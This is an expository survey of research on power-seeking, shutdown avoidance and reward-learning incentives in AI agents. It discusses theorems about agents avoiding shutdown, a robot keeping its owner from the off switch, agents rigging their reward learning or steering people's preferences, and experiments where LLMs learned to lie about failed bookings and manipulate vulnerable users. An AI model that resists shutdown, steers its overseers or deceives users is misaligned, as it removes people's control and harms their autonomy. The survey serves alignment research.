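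Say the robot can move to a dead end, which has one final state where it will stay forever, or to a hub, from which it can go on to any of three final states. It is patient enough that only the final state matters. The dead end has a POWER of 1/2 and the hub has 3/4.

A robot with a fixed reward function goes to the final state with the highest reward. Each of the four final states is equally likely to be the best, and three of them are reached through the hub, so three quarters of reward functions send the robot to the hub. Counting gives the same result. If a reward function makes the dead end best, swapping the dead end's reward with that of any of the hub's three final states gives a reward function that sends the robot to the hub. So for every reward function that sends the robot to the dead end, there are three that send it to the hub.

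Turner and colleagues' proofs use this kind of swap. They say that "most" reward functions favour an action if, leaving out ties, at least half of the ways of shuffling a set of rewards among the states favour it. One of their results holds for any discount factor, but it requires the options after one action to contain an exact copy of the options after the other, and few real environments meet this condition. Another result covers agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. For these agents, we can ignore the route and compare only the places where they could end up, and most reward functions favour the larger set of places.

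Shutdown is a single final state, so most reward functions lead such an agent to avoid it. The same theorem implies that the robot will tend not to settle in the exact centre of the living room, which is one place among many. But the robot can pass through the living room on its way to somewhere else, which isn't possible with shutdown because it is final.

Power-seeking in this sense includes some behaviour we would like. Under most reward functions, a robot does better by not breaking a vase straight away, because it can still break the vase later but can't mend it once it's broken.

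The theorems assume that the environment is finite and that the agent sees all of it and behaves optimally. They also give equal weight to every shuffled version of a reward function, although designers try to pick good ones. Turner and colleagues reply that it may be hard to find a reward function that doesn't reward bad power-seeking. They conjecture that patient agents tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, but say they don't yet formally understand when POWER-seeking takes power away from others.

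### From optimal agents to trained ones

Real agents are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition. A decision-maker is *retargetable* if we can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another by changing its settings. The paper's example is a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man in which the player can die to a ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Death is the best outcome in two of them, and a fruit is best in the other four. In general, if each setting that leads to death can be altered in n ways that lead to survival, and no two of the altered settings are the same, then settings that lead to survival are at least n times as common as settings that lead to death.

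The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that always goes left whatever its settings are, but it does apply to many others, including some that don't maximise anything. It should usually apply to an agent that learns from a person's answers, since the reason for asking is that different answers lead to different behaviour. However, asking can change which settings are likely, because a person's answers aren't random.

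In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider the goals that an agent might learn in training. For example, when an agent was trained to play the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level. The goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level both fit that training perfectly, and when researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Krakovna and Kramar call the reward functions that fit an agent's training its *training-compatible goals*.

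Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Suppose there are n states that it could reach by carrying on and then return to often enough. Any goal that favours shutdown must give the shutdown state a higher reward than each of these states. Swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of any one of them produces a goal that favours carrying on. The new goal still fits the training, because the agent never saw these states in training. At least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90% if n is 9. The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal at all, that training picks one at random from the compatible set, that rewards are never negative, that the agent is patient, and that it can't get back from the new situation to anything it saw in training. They list these as simplifications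 for later work to relax.

A reward-uncertain agent could use the same set of goals as its posterior instead of settling on one of them. If it has the same expectations about every state it hasn't seen, then each of those states has the same positive expected reward. The agent would collect that reward once if it shut down and many times if it carried on, so it would never shut down, whereas up to one in ten of the fixed-reward agents might. This result depends heavily on the assumption that rewards are never negative. If unseen states were worth zero on average, the agent would be indifferent between shutting down and carrying on, unless it expected to learn more.

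### An agent that will learn its reward later

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study an agent that does expect to learn more. In their *delayed-specification assistance game*, the agent starts with a probability distribution over reward functions. At a random time, a person tells it the true reward function, and it acts optimally from then on. Until then, it can't learn anything about the reward or affect when the person tells it. The paper compares the agent to an Uber driver without a customer, who does well to wait near many likely pick-ups.

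Their Theorem 2.7 splits the value of what the agent does while it waits into two parts:

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^i\,\bar R(s_i)\Big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{t+1}\,\text{POWER}_D(s_t,\gamma)\big]$$

R̄ is the average of the candidate rewards, so the left part is the reward the agent expects to collect up to the moment she tells it. The right part is its POWER at that moment, discounted for the delay. The best policy balances the two. If she is unlikely ever to speak, the right part becomes negligible and the agent maximises the average reward, like a fixed-reward agent. If the agent knows so little that the average reward is the same in every state, the left part makes no difference and the agent should maximise POWER alone.

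Theorem 2.9 covers the case where the person has the same probability p of speaking at every step. The agent can then ignore the uncertainty and plan with an ordinary reward function,

$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s)] + p\,\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s,\gamma)]$$

and a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. At each step, there is a probability p that she speaks, in which case the agent gets the value of acting optimally from where it stands. Otherwise it gets one step of average reward and carries on. The lower discount factor accounts for the chance that the waiting has already ended. This spares the agent the heavy computation that a POMDP usually needs.

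We can use R′ to find how small p can be before the robot prefers the dead end. Take γ = 0.99, and suppose the dead end gives an average reward of 0.5 per step, or 50 in total after discounting. The hub gives no reward while the robot waits there, but it is worth about 74 once the robot knows which final state is best. Then R′ is 0.5(1 − p) + 50p for the dead end and about 74p for the hub. The hub's R′ is higher if p is above about 2%, so the robot would give up all its reward in the meantime to keep its options open, as long as it expects an answer within about 50 steps.

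### What the hub is worth to each agent

The contrast with fixed-reward agents is clearest if the robot learns its reward immediately after its one move. If it chooses the dead end, it gets 0.5 on average. If it chooses the hub, it can pick the best of three final states once it knows its reward, so it averages 0.75. The reward-uncertain robot therefore always chooses the hub, which is the better choice for only three quarters of fixed-reward robots.

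Uncertainty alone doesn't make a robot want more options. A robot that will never learn its reward expects 0.5 from every final state, so it has no preference for the hub. A robot that can ask about its reward wants options only because it expects to learn from the answer how to use them.

Now suppose that entering the hub costs something. The uncertain robot still enters if it expects the cost to be less than 0.25.

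| Cost of entering the hub | Share of fixed-reward robots that enter | Does the reward-uncertain robot enter? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | Yes |
| 0.2 | 55% | Yes |
| 0.3 | 45% | No |
| 0.5 | 27% | No |

So uncertainty can also reduce power-seeking. When reaching the hub means giving up a lot of reward, some fixed-reward robots still go there because they know that something very good lies beyond it. The uncertain robot can only decide by the average, so it doesn't go. But it would give up more reward to reach a larger hub, up to 0.49 for one with 99 final states instead of three.

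An appendix in the 2019 paper by Turner and colleagues contains an environment where the difference between the two kinds of agent is larger. Going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3. Only a third of fixed-reward agents go north, because for the other two thirds it is a detour. A patient agent that learns its reward right after the first move would always go north, because it doesn't yet know whether north is a detour.

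In the delayed-specification game, D is the agent's own uncertainty about what the person wants, whereas in the first case it was an observer's uncertainty about what an unknown agent would do. The agent therefore keeps open only the options the person might want it to use. A robot waiting to hear whether she wants an apple pie or a cherry pie has no reason to stockpile cement. As the agent learns more about what she wants, it needs fewer options. On this account, an agent is most worrying when it is very unsure what the person wants, very patient, and confident that someone will soon tell it in full.

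### A switch that carries no information

If the dead end represents being switched off, the reward-uncertain robot always avoids it, whereas a quarter of fixed-reward robots would accept it. This seems to contradict the off-switch game, where uncertainty about the reward makes a robot accept shutdown.

The two results are consistent because shutdown means something different in each. In the off-switch game, the robot's owner switches it off because she knows its action would be bad, so her decision is evidence about the reward. In the hub example, being off is one of the states the robot might end up in, and the robot learns nothing about its reward when somebody tries to switch it off.

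Suppose we add this evidence to the example. The owner reaches for the switch if being off is the best of the four final states, and leaves the robot alone otherwise. When she reaches for it, the robot can infer that being off is worth 0.8 on average, the expected maximum of four draws. The best state beyond the hub is worth only 0.6, the expected second-highest draw, so the robot lets her switch it off. It would still let her if she made the wrong decision less than one time in seven.

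But this assumes that going to the hub rules out being off. If the robot could keep her away from the switch until it learned the reward, and then switch itself off if that were best, it would get the best of all four final states, worth 0.8 on average. If she errs one time in ten, letting her use the switch is worth 0.7, so the robot gains 0.1 by keeping her away from it. This is Yudkowsky's objection again, and it is stronger here because the robot is certain that it will get a complete answer later.

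### Keeping options open and taking them from people

So far, the robot has gained options without taking any from other people. In a shared flat, it might gain use of the car by having a spare key cut, or by taking its owner's only key and hiding it, which would stop her from using the car. Its POWER rises by the same amount in both cases, because the formula includes only what the robot can do.

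The average reward might make the robot prefer the spare key. Suppose the robot can reach the hub only by taking her key, and it assigns probability one half to candidate rewards that deduct 0.6 for doing so. The expected deduction is 0.3, so it leaves the key alone. If the probability is only one third, the expected deduction is 0.2, so it takes the key. The robot holds back because it already suspects that people mind losing their keys, and the less it knows about this, the less it holds back. A designer who wants an uncertain agent to be restrained therefore has to put that suspicion into its prior.

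Turner and colleagues warn in their 2022 paper that an agent sharing an environment with people may prevent them from correcting it, so that it can better pursue its present objective. It may also wander so far away that they can no longer easily reach it. Their theorems can't capture either problem, because nothing the agent does in their game affects whether the person speaks.

If we drop that assumption, the comparison favours the uncertain agent in one respect. If somebody reaches the robot at the hub with probability q, the hub is worth 0.5 + 0.25q, so a hub where nobody can reach it is worth no more than the dead end. A robot that needs an answer therefore has a reason, which a fixed-reward robot lacks, to stay where people can give it one and to make sure that they are able to. However, it needs people only as a source of answers, and a person can still answer questions while locked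 in her home.

A more direct approach is to make people's power the objective. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, describe a robot that doesn't try to find out what people actually want. It considers a wide range of goals that a person might have, estimates her probability of achieving each one, and measures her power as

$$W = \log_2 \sum_{g} V(g)^{\zeta}$$

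where V(g) is the probability that she achieves goal g, and ζ is greater than 1. If she could choose any of eight outcomes with certainty, she would have 3 bits of power. If the robot hid her car key and this left her with four of them, she would have 2. Raising the probabilities to the power ζ favours options she can rely on, so a choice between two certain outcomes counts for more than a choice between two coin tosses.

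The robot adds up the power of everyone affected, giving extra weight to people who have little, and maximises the total "softly" to reduce the risk of over-optimisation. It assumes that each person expects the worst from any action it hasn't ruled out, so it can raise her power by making promises, such as always responding to a certain command in a certain way. Heitzig and Potham expect such a robot to follow orders and accept correction, and they cautiously suggest that the approach may be safer than giving an agent a utility function directly. The approach depends on the robot having a decent model of the world and of how people make decisions. If it works, it will be because the robot's objective counts other people's options, and uncertainty about the reward doesn't make an objective do that.

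### Two gridworld experiments

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that brings several of these results together, describes a method called *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP. The agent gets its ordinary reward minus a penalty for changing its ability to achieve other goals:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R_{\text{env}}(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

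Q_i(s, a) is the best total reward the agent could get on goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Because the formula uses absolute values, it penalizes the agent for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. The other goals can be random. The hope is that an agent that stays able to pursue random goals will also stay able to pursue the right one.

In the 2022 paper on delayed specification, Turner and colleagues tested AUP with 20 random goals in two small gridworlds. In "Options", the agent must reach a goal without irreversibly pushing a crate into a corner. In "Damage", it must avoid bumping into a person walking back and forth. An ordinary agent, which they call "vanilla", maximised only the reward for reaching the goal. After ten steps, they scored each agent as though it had just learned a new true reward and would act optimally from then on. They used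 a discount factor of 0.996, which makes one point per step worth 250 in total.

| AUP's score minus the vanilla agent's | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random true rewards: share where AUP did better | 78% | 49% |
| 1,000 random true rewards: mean difference | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 random true rewards: median difference | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Intended reward: 1 for the goal, −2 for the side effect | 472 | 495 |
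| The exact opposite of the intended reward | −2 | −20 |

AUP did far better than the vanilla agent on the intended reward, as its designers meant it to. It also lost very little on the opposite reward, which rewards the side effect, because it could still cause the side effect after the correction. The vanilla agent couldn't undo the side effect. On random rewards, AUP had a clear advantage in Options and almost none in Damage, and Turner and colleagues don't know why the two differ.

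These results support the idea that an agent should keep its options open if its objective might change. They are weaker evidence about power-seeking in uncertain agents, because neither agent was uncertain about its reward. Both maximised a fixed reward, and the researchers used the later correction only to calculate scores. AUP also penalises gains in power, which a POWER-maximising agent would seek. In an extra experiment, Turner and colleagues removed the absolute value, so that the agent was penalised for gaining abilities and, in theory, rewarded for losing them. It behaved exactly as before. Since this change made no difference, these gridworlds are probably too simple to show whether an agent would take power given the chance.

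Turner writes in his thesis that he does not offer an approach that reliably prevents agents from seeking power.

### The hopeful argument, step by step

Liampas, whose method asks about candidate rewards in batches of environments, comes close to arguing that asking questions reduces power-seeking, but never claims it outright. In the preprint's introduction, Liampas calls for a policy that "doesn't cause the agent to pursue power or use manipulative methods", and presents reward learning as a way to get the behaviour we want. The conclusion that asking questions reduces power-seeking would follow only if the agent learned the true reward, the true reward counted against taking power, the agent was safe until it had learned that reward, and the agent couldn't steer what it learned.

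In Liampas's simulations, the agent learned the true reward, but the answers were simulated and the reward was one the agent could represent. Liampas acknowledges that a person doesn't know her own true reward function and would find it very hard to judge a candidate from its weights. He suggests showing her the route each candidate leads to, highlighting where the routes differ, and letting her preview how the agent would behave with and without caution. None of this would help if the agent had no feature for something she cares about.

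In the preprint, the true reward is a weighted sum of each cell's features, minus a small penalty per step. Such a reward can penalise taking power only if one of the features represents it, such as whether the owner can still reach the switch. Once the agent is certain of its reward, it is a fixed-reward agent and will seek as much power as that reward makes worthwhile. A complete account of what the owner wants would surely include not being locked out of her own flat, but it might not include anything about her neighbours, and she may even want the robot to gain power over them.

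Liampas's cautious planner has an unexpected safety advantage between batches. It plans as though its current scores for each state were final, so it behaves like a fixed-reward agent until the next update and never heads for a hub because of what it might learn there. Shah's pie-baking assistant, by contrast, plans around future answers. If the cautious planner did the same, its caution would make the hub *more* attractive, because the best of three draws varies less than a single draw. With a variance coefficient of 1, the most reward it would give up to enter the hub would rise from 0.25 to about 0.30.

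Liampas measured regret and variance, neither of which measures power-seeking. An agent can have zero regret and still take a great deal of power if the true reward favours it. Variance would be low for a power grab that scored about the same under all the agent's remaining candidate reward functions. The gridworld experiments with AUP compared two agents that never asked anything. So neither study tested whether an agent takes less power when it asks about its reward.

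A direct test would put both kinds of agent, with equal planning ability, in the same environment with a working off switch and something to gain by taking a person's resources. Researchers would count how often each agent blocked the switch or took the resources, and would vary how much the agent had to give up to do so and how likely it was to get an answer. If the hub example is a good guide, the agent that asks will take power more often than the other when it has to give up little, and less often when it has to give up a lot.

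Finally, both studies are designed so that the agent can't steer what it is told about the reward. In the delayed-specification game, the person reveals the true reward at a time that the agent can't affect, and Liampas's program calculates its answers from a reward that never changes. A household robot could steer its owner's answers, because it chooses when to ask her, what to show her first, and how to word the question.

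## Can the agent steer the answers it gets?

An agent that learns its reward function while maximising it can raise its score either by doing better on the function it already has or by steering the learning towards one that is easier to satisfy. For example, a robot that finds ordering takeaway easier than cooking has a reason to ask its owner about dinner when she is tired and more likely to choose takeaway. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out when a learning process creates this incentive. They found that an agent may also gain by choosing whom to ask, or by asking nobody.

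### Which parent to ask

The running example is a child who asks one parent which career to aim for. The reward function R_B rewards becoming a banker, and R_D rewards becoming a doctor. Becoming a banker is easier, so a child who ends up with R_B scores 10 and one who ends up with R_D scores 1. The answer is final, whichever parent the child asks.

A *learning process* here is a rule that takes the complete history h of what the agent did and saw, and returns probabilities over reward functions, P(R | h). Whether the child's rule can go wrong depends on what the parents would say:

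- Suppose the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can then choose a career by choosing a parent, and asks the mother. This process is *riggable*, because the agent's actions change which reward function it should expect to end up with.
- Suppose the parents always agree, and the child thinks they are equally likely to favour either career. Asking either parent then reveals something that was already settled. This process is *uninfluenceable*, because the reward function depends only on facts that the agent's actions can't alter.
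- Suppose each parent's answer is an independent coin toss. The child can't expect a better answer from one parent than from the other, so the process is *unriggable*. But the child still influences the result, because when the parents disagree, the career depends on which of them the child happened to ask.

To define unriggability exactly, let R̄(h) be the average of the reward functions after history h, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the expected value of R̄(h) is the same for every policy. It is uninfluenceable if

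$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

where each μ is a possible environment, including how the people in it would answer. The environment alone fixes the reward function, and the history only tells the agent which environment it is in. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

A riggable process can make an agent give up reward. Suppose asking the mother subtracts 1 point under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9 points, while asking the father yields 1. Yet asking the father would have scored 10 instead of 9 under the banker reward function, and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor reward function. The child picks the option that is worse under both because it also changes which reward function applies. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does this. Every riggable process, however,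 leads to it under some relabelling of the reward functions.

### An agent that would rather not know

Armstrong and colleagues turned the example into a small gridworld. The money is one step north of the robot, the stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. The money is worth 10 under R_B, the stethoscope is worth 1 under R_D, and every step costs 0.1. The first parent the robot reaches settles its reward function. If it asks neither, it gives each reward function a weight of one half.

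The researchers treated the mother's answer as the correct one. They compared a standard agent, which follows the rule above, with a "counterfactual" agent that acts on whatever the mother would say if asked.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Score it credits itself with | Its score by the correct reward | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
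| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Independent coin tosses | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, either equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, both agents know in advance that the parents will say "doctor". If the standard agent asked, it would be left with R_D and could earn at most 0.7. If it doesn't ask, it can count the money at half its value, which comes to 4.9 after one step, so it doesn't ask. The counterfactual agent doesn't ask either, but it goes straight to the stethoscope because it already knows what the mother would say. The standard agent's rule doesn't count an answer until a parent has given it, even when the agent can predict it with certainty. The same flaw makes the standard agent ask a pointless question in the second row, where it takes five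 steps to reach money that was one step away.

This gridworld has only 36 combinations of position and belief, so it shows that the incentive exists but gives little evidence of how often it would arise elsewhere. A designer could close this particular loophole by making the money worthless until the agent has asked, but the agent would still choose to ask the more convenient parent.

### Losing at chess on purpose

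In the third row of the table, the process is unriggable, but the agent always asks the father and so follows the wrong parent whenever the two disagree. Armstrong and colleagues use chess to show that an agent can deliberately manipulate an unriggable process. A coin toss decides which side the agent plays. If it plays white, it gets 1 point if white wins, and if it plays black, it gets 1 point if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides.

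Swapping the reward functions reverses which one goes with which side, but each still has a probability of one half. The average reward function before the toss is therefore unchanged, and the process is unriggable. The agent still gains from the swap, because it then gets its point when its opponent wins, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Against an equal opponent, and ignoring draws, it would score about 0.5 without the swap and close to 1 with it.

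Armstrong and colleagues also prove that unriggable and uninfluenceable processes are partly equivalent. For every unriggable process, we can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history, provided we allow enough possible environments. The same behavior is optimal for an agent under both.

The constructed process can involve very odd reward functions, though. For the parents who answer independently, the true reward has to be 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D if both would say "banker", and 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D if they would disagree. When the mother says "banker", the father is still equally likely to give either answer, so the expected reward is the average of these two functions, which is R_B. Neither parent had such a reward function in mind. The chess process is also unriggable, so the same construction gives an uninfluenceable process under which the agent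 still loses the game on purpose. Making a process uninfluenceable therefore helps only if the facts the agent learns are about what the person wants.

### The counterfactual remedy

Suppose we tell an agent to maximise the reward function that somebody wrote down and sealed in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can't change what that function was. If we instead tell it to maximise whatever function the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own and put that inside. Armstrong and colleagues suggest asking it to maximise the function the envelope *would have* contained if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own function in the envelope, but that function is no evidence of what the envelope would have contained without the agent.

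Their general method can make any learning process uninfluenceable:

1. The designer fixes a default policy, such as staying switched off, which the agent doesn't get to optimise.
2. For each environment it considers possible, the agent works out what history the default policy would have led to.
3. It applies the original learning process to that imagined history, which gives it probabilities over reward functions for that environment.
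4. It uses what it really sees to judge which environment it is in, and maximises the resulting average reward.

In the gridworld, the mother's answer counted as correct because the default policy was to walk three steps east, straight to her. If the default had been to walk west, the father's answer would have counted instead. So when people disagree, this remedy has the designer, rather than the agent, choose whom to believe.

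The agent must also predict answers to questions it never asked. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it can learn to do this if people's answers come from stable causes that work the same way in real and imagined cases. They add that the calculation can take a lot of computation, and that the agent may ignore a real correction if the person wouldn't have made it under the default policy. This is a serious drawback in a method meant to keep people in control. For example, if a robot breaks a vase and its owner tells it to stay away from vases, it may ignore her because she wouldn't have said so had it been switched off.

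Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Making a process uninfluenceable therefore takes a lot of rigorous work in advance, including defining "asking" and "parent" in terms a machine can apply.

Everitt and colleagues also describe a simpler design, in which the agent always plans as though its current reward function were final. Under certain assumptions, it has no reason to invite or resist changes to its reward function. But it can't plan around future answers, so it would never make the pie crust before finding out which filling Alice wants. They suggest an agent could plan around answers but ignore possible changes to the process that interprets them. If the learning went wrong, people could replace the process and the agent would have no reason to stop them.

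### What a correct model of the answers does

In an assistance game, the true reward θ is a fixed fact and the person's answers are evidence about it. Suppose the agent has a correct model of how she answers each question q. Then its posterior has to equal its prior on average:

$$\sum_{a} P(a \mid q)\,P(\theta \mid a, q) = P(\theta)$$

The agent can expect asking to make it more certain about the reward function, but it can't expect asking to make it believe more strongly in the one that would suit it best. It knows that if it pushes the person towards an answer, it will learn less from that answer.

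Suppose banking and medicine are equally likely to be the right career for the child. Banking is worth 10 points if it is right, medicine is worth 1 if it is right, and the wrong career is worth nothing. If the child asks the mother a neutral question, she answers correctly, and the child can expect 5.5 points. If the child instead asks "Wouldn't I make a great banker?", she says yes 95% of the time, whatever she thinks. A child who understands this learns nothing from her answer and chooses banking, which gives an expected 5 points, so the neutral question is better.

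Now suppose the child can predict how the mother will respond to the leading question, but still takes every answer at face value. The child then expects the leading question to be worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1, or 9.55 points, so it asks that question. The leading question is really worth about 4.8 points, less than the neutral question.

The incentive to rig the answers comes back because the child forecasts them accurately but interprets them naively. An agent could easily end up in this position, because it hears people's answers and can learn to forecast them, but never observes the true reward. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent therefore can't learn from data how answers relate to the true reward, so the designer has to specify this. Designers usually choose the noisy-choice formula with its rationality parameter β. This formula describes someone pursuing her own aims and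 doesn't cover answers that the agent has tampered with. As agents get better at predicting people, the gap between forecast and interpretation could widen.

Wording affects real people's answers, though not always as intended. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers reworded a question about which of two paths people preferred, to make the answers fit a particular model of how people judge paths. The rewording did not significantly shift the answers towards that model, but it did significantly shift them towards a different one.

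Under certain assumptions, Everitt and colleagues show that an agent learning directly about the true reward would influence people's answers only to make them more informative. One assumption is that an answer affects the world only through what the agent does next. This can fail in a household, where an owner who says she wants to keep her old clothes may then start unpacking them herself. Seeking more information can also be harmful, and Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates someone to find out what she prefers.

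Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that even an assistant that shares a person's goals can also have a reason to hide things from her. One reason is to find out what she likes. For example, if she can see that the apples have gone off, she takes a pear, and the assistant learns nothing about which fruit she prefers. Hiding the state of the apples makes her choice more revealing. This incentive disappears if she can tell the assistant her preferences, or if she plays the game optimally.

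The noisy-choice formula gives the robot another reason to hide information. Suppose one of a commuter's two routes to work is better than the other by 1 point on dry days and by 10 on wet days, which are equally common, and β is 1. If she knows the forecast, the formula predicts that she will take the worse route on 27% of dry days. If the robot hides the forecast, she sees an average advantage of 5.5 points and almost never takes the worse route. Hiding the forecast therefore raises her expected reward by about 0.1 points. Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception, because somebody who knows the robot's policy can still form accurate beliefs, though a real person would rarely know it that well.

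### When the agent changes what people want

A correct model of the answers helps because the agent can't change the true reward. But people's preferences do change, and the agent may cause the change. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allow for changing preferences in their learning algorithms for assistance games, but they assume that the sequence of preferences is fixed before the game starts, which rules out any influence from the assistant.

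*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its *dynamic-reward MDP*, the person's reward function θ can change at every step, and the chance of each change depends on what the agent does. In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob currently values this at −100, but once he has changed, he values each further exposure at +100.

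If doing nothing is worth 0, converting Bob is worth a total of 0 after two steps and 100 after three. A system that maximises his satisfaction at each moment and plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him. It can do this while understanding everything he says and correctly predicting that he will want the conspiracy theories and sincerely say so.

The designer has to decide which of Bob's preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible rules, including these five:

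| Preferences that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | The system converts him if it plans far enough ahead |
| Bob's at the end | The system converts him even if it plans only one step ahead |
| Bob's at the start | If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one |
| Those Bob would have had without the system | The system can't help him improve on them |
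| All those Bob could come to have, each of which must rate the system's policy at least as highly as doing nothing | The system does nothing |

The fourth rule, which resembles the counterfactual remedy, doesn't always prevent influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate it once he became one. A system that serves the preferences he would have had without it will encourage him to write poetry, which changes his preferences and makes him miserable. Each of the eight rules either allows influence that people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be useful.

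Limiting how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases, a system that plans far enough ahead will influence someone if her changed preferences are easier to satisfy in the long run. But a system that plans only one step ahead will show people clickbait, which earns reward now but loses their trust later.

A ban on all influence would also rule out tutors and therapists. The mathematics doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. If we replace the conspiracy theories with piano lessons, the same numbers describe a pupil who hates the first lesson and loves the rest. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers have to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes *bounded influence*, a compromise that limits how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences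 compared with a baseline policy. This would probably prevent the worst cases, but somebody still has to choose the baseline and the limit.

### Experiments on steering

Williams, Carroll and colleagues later tested whether language models would learn to manipulate the people who rate them, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. When its booking tool failed, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who tried it gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead.

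In simulated therapy conversations where only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, the model also learned to give it to those users and behave normally with almost everyone else. Adding safety data to the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety evaluations. Filtering out bad conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. These results show that training on feedback can produce manipulation, but because the users were simulated and the model was small, they don't show how common it is in current systems.

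Conversations with language models can also shift what real people say they value, even if nobody trained the models to do this. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had told the models to help participants think without recommending a decision or promoting any values. A control group read a fixed, AI-written list of considerations.

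Participants who had talked to a model gave more weight to their personal interests, relative to their obligations to others, than the control group did. The effect was small to medium (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) and had largely faded by the next task. Even so, an agent that asks about someone's values at the end of a conversation could mistake its own temporary influence for a lasting preference.

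### Steering answers as power over people

Steering people's answers is a form of power over them. A person controls an agent that is uncertain about its reward by telling it what she wants. If the agent decides what she will tell it, it has taken that control from her, even if it follows every instruction and she can still switch it off, since it has made sure that she won't want to.

An agent that learns its reward function by asking its owner can therefore have a motive to change her mind about candidate rewards, since this could get it an easier reward function unless its learning process rules that out. Some fixed-reward agents lack this motive because they can't change their reward function this way, though they might still deceive her to avoid being switched off. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering",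 in which a system's own objectives end up in its user's preferences after long interaction, so that the system appears to be doing only what the user wants.

A measure of human power can easily be too narrow to capture steering. Heitzig and Potham's robot, for instance, counts how many different goals a person could achieve, and changing which of those goals she wants needn't change the count. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that covers steering. It defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values.

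They looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to disempower the user, though rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. They mostly measured potential rather than actual harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user believed or did afterwards.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Some users may want to hand decisions over, but an agent that treated these ratings as evidence of what people want would learn to take more decisions away from them. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training. Its developers had explicitly trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes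 scored the more disempowering answer higher.

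## What if the person answers badly or the right reward is not on the list?

People give misleading answers even when nobody is steering them, because they get tired, miss details and misjudge consequences. An agent allows for this through its rationality parameter β, but β describes only one kind of mistake, and adjusting it doesn't fix the problem if the true reward is missing from the agent's list of candidates.

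### What β assumes

In the noisy-choice formula, the chance of a mistake depends only on β and on how much better one option is than the other. The worse option is never the more likely choice, and mistakes are independent, so they average out over many questions. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues point out in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) that designers often set β to 1 or some other convenient value and use it for every kind of feedback.

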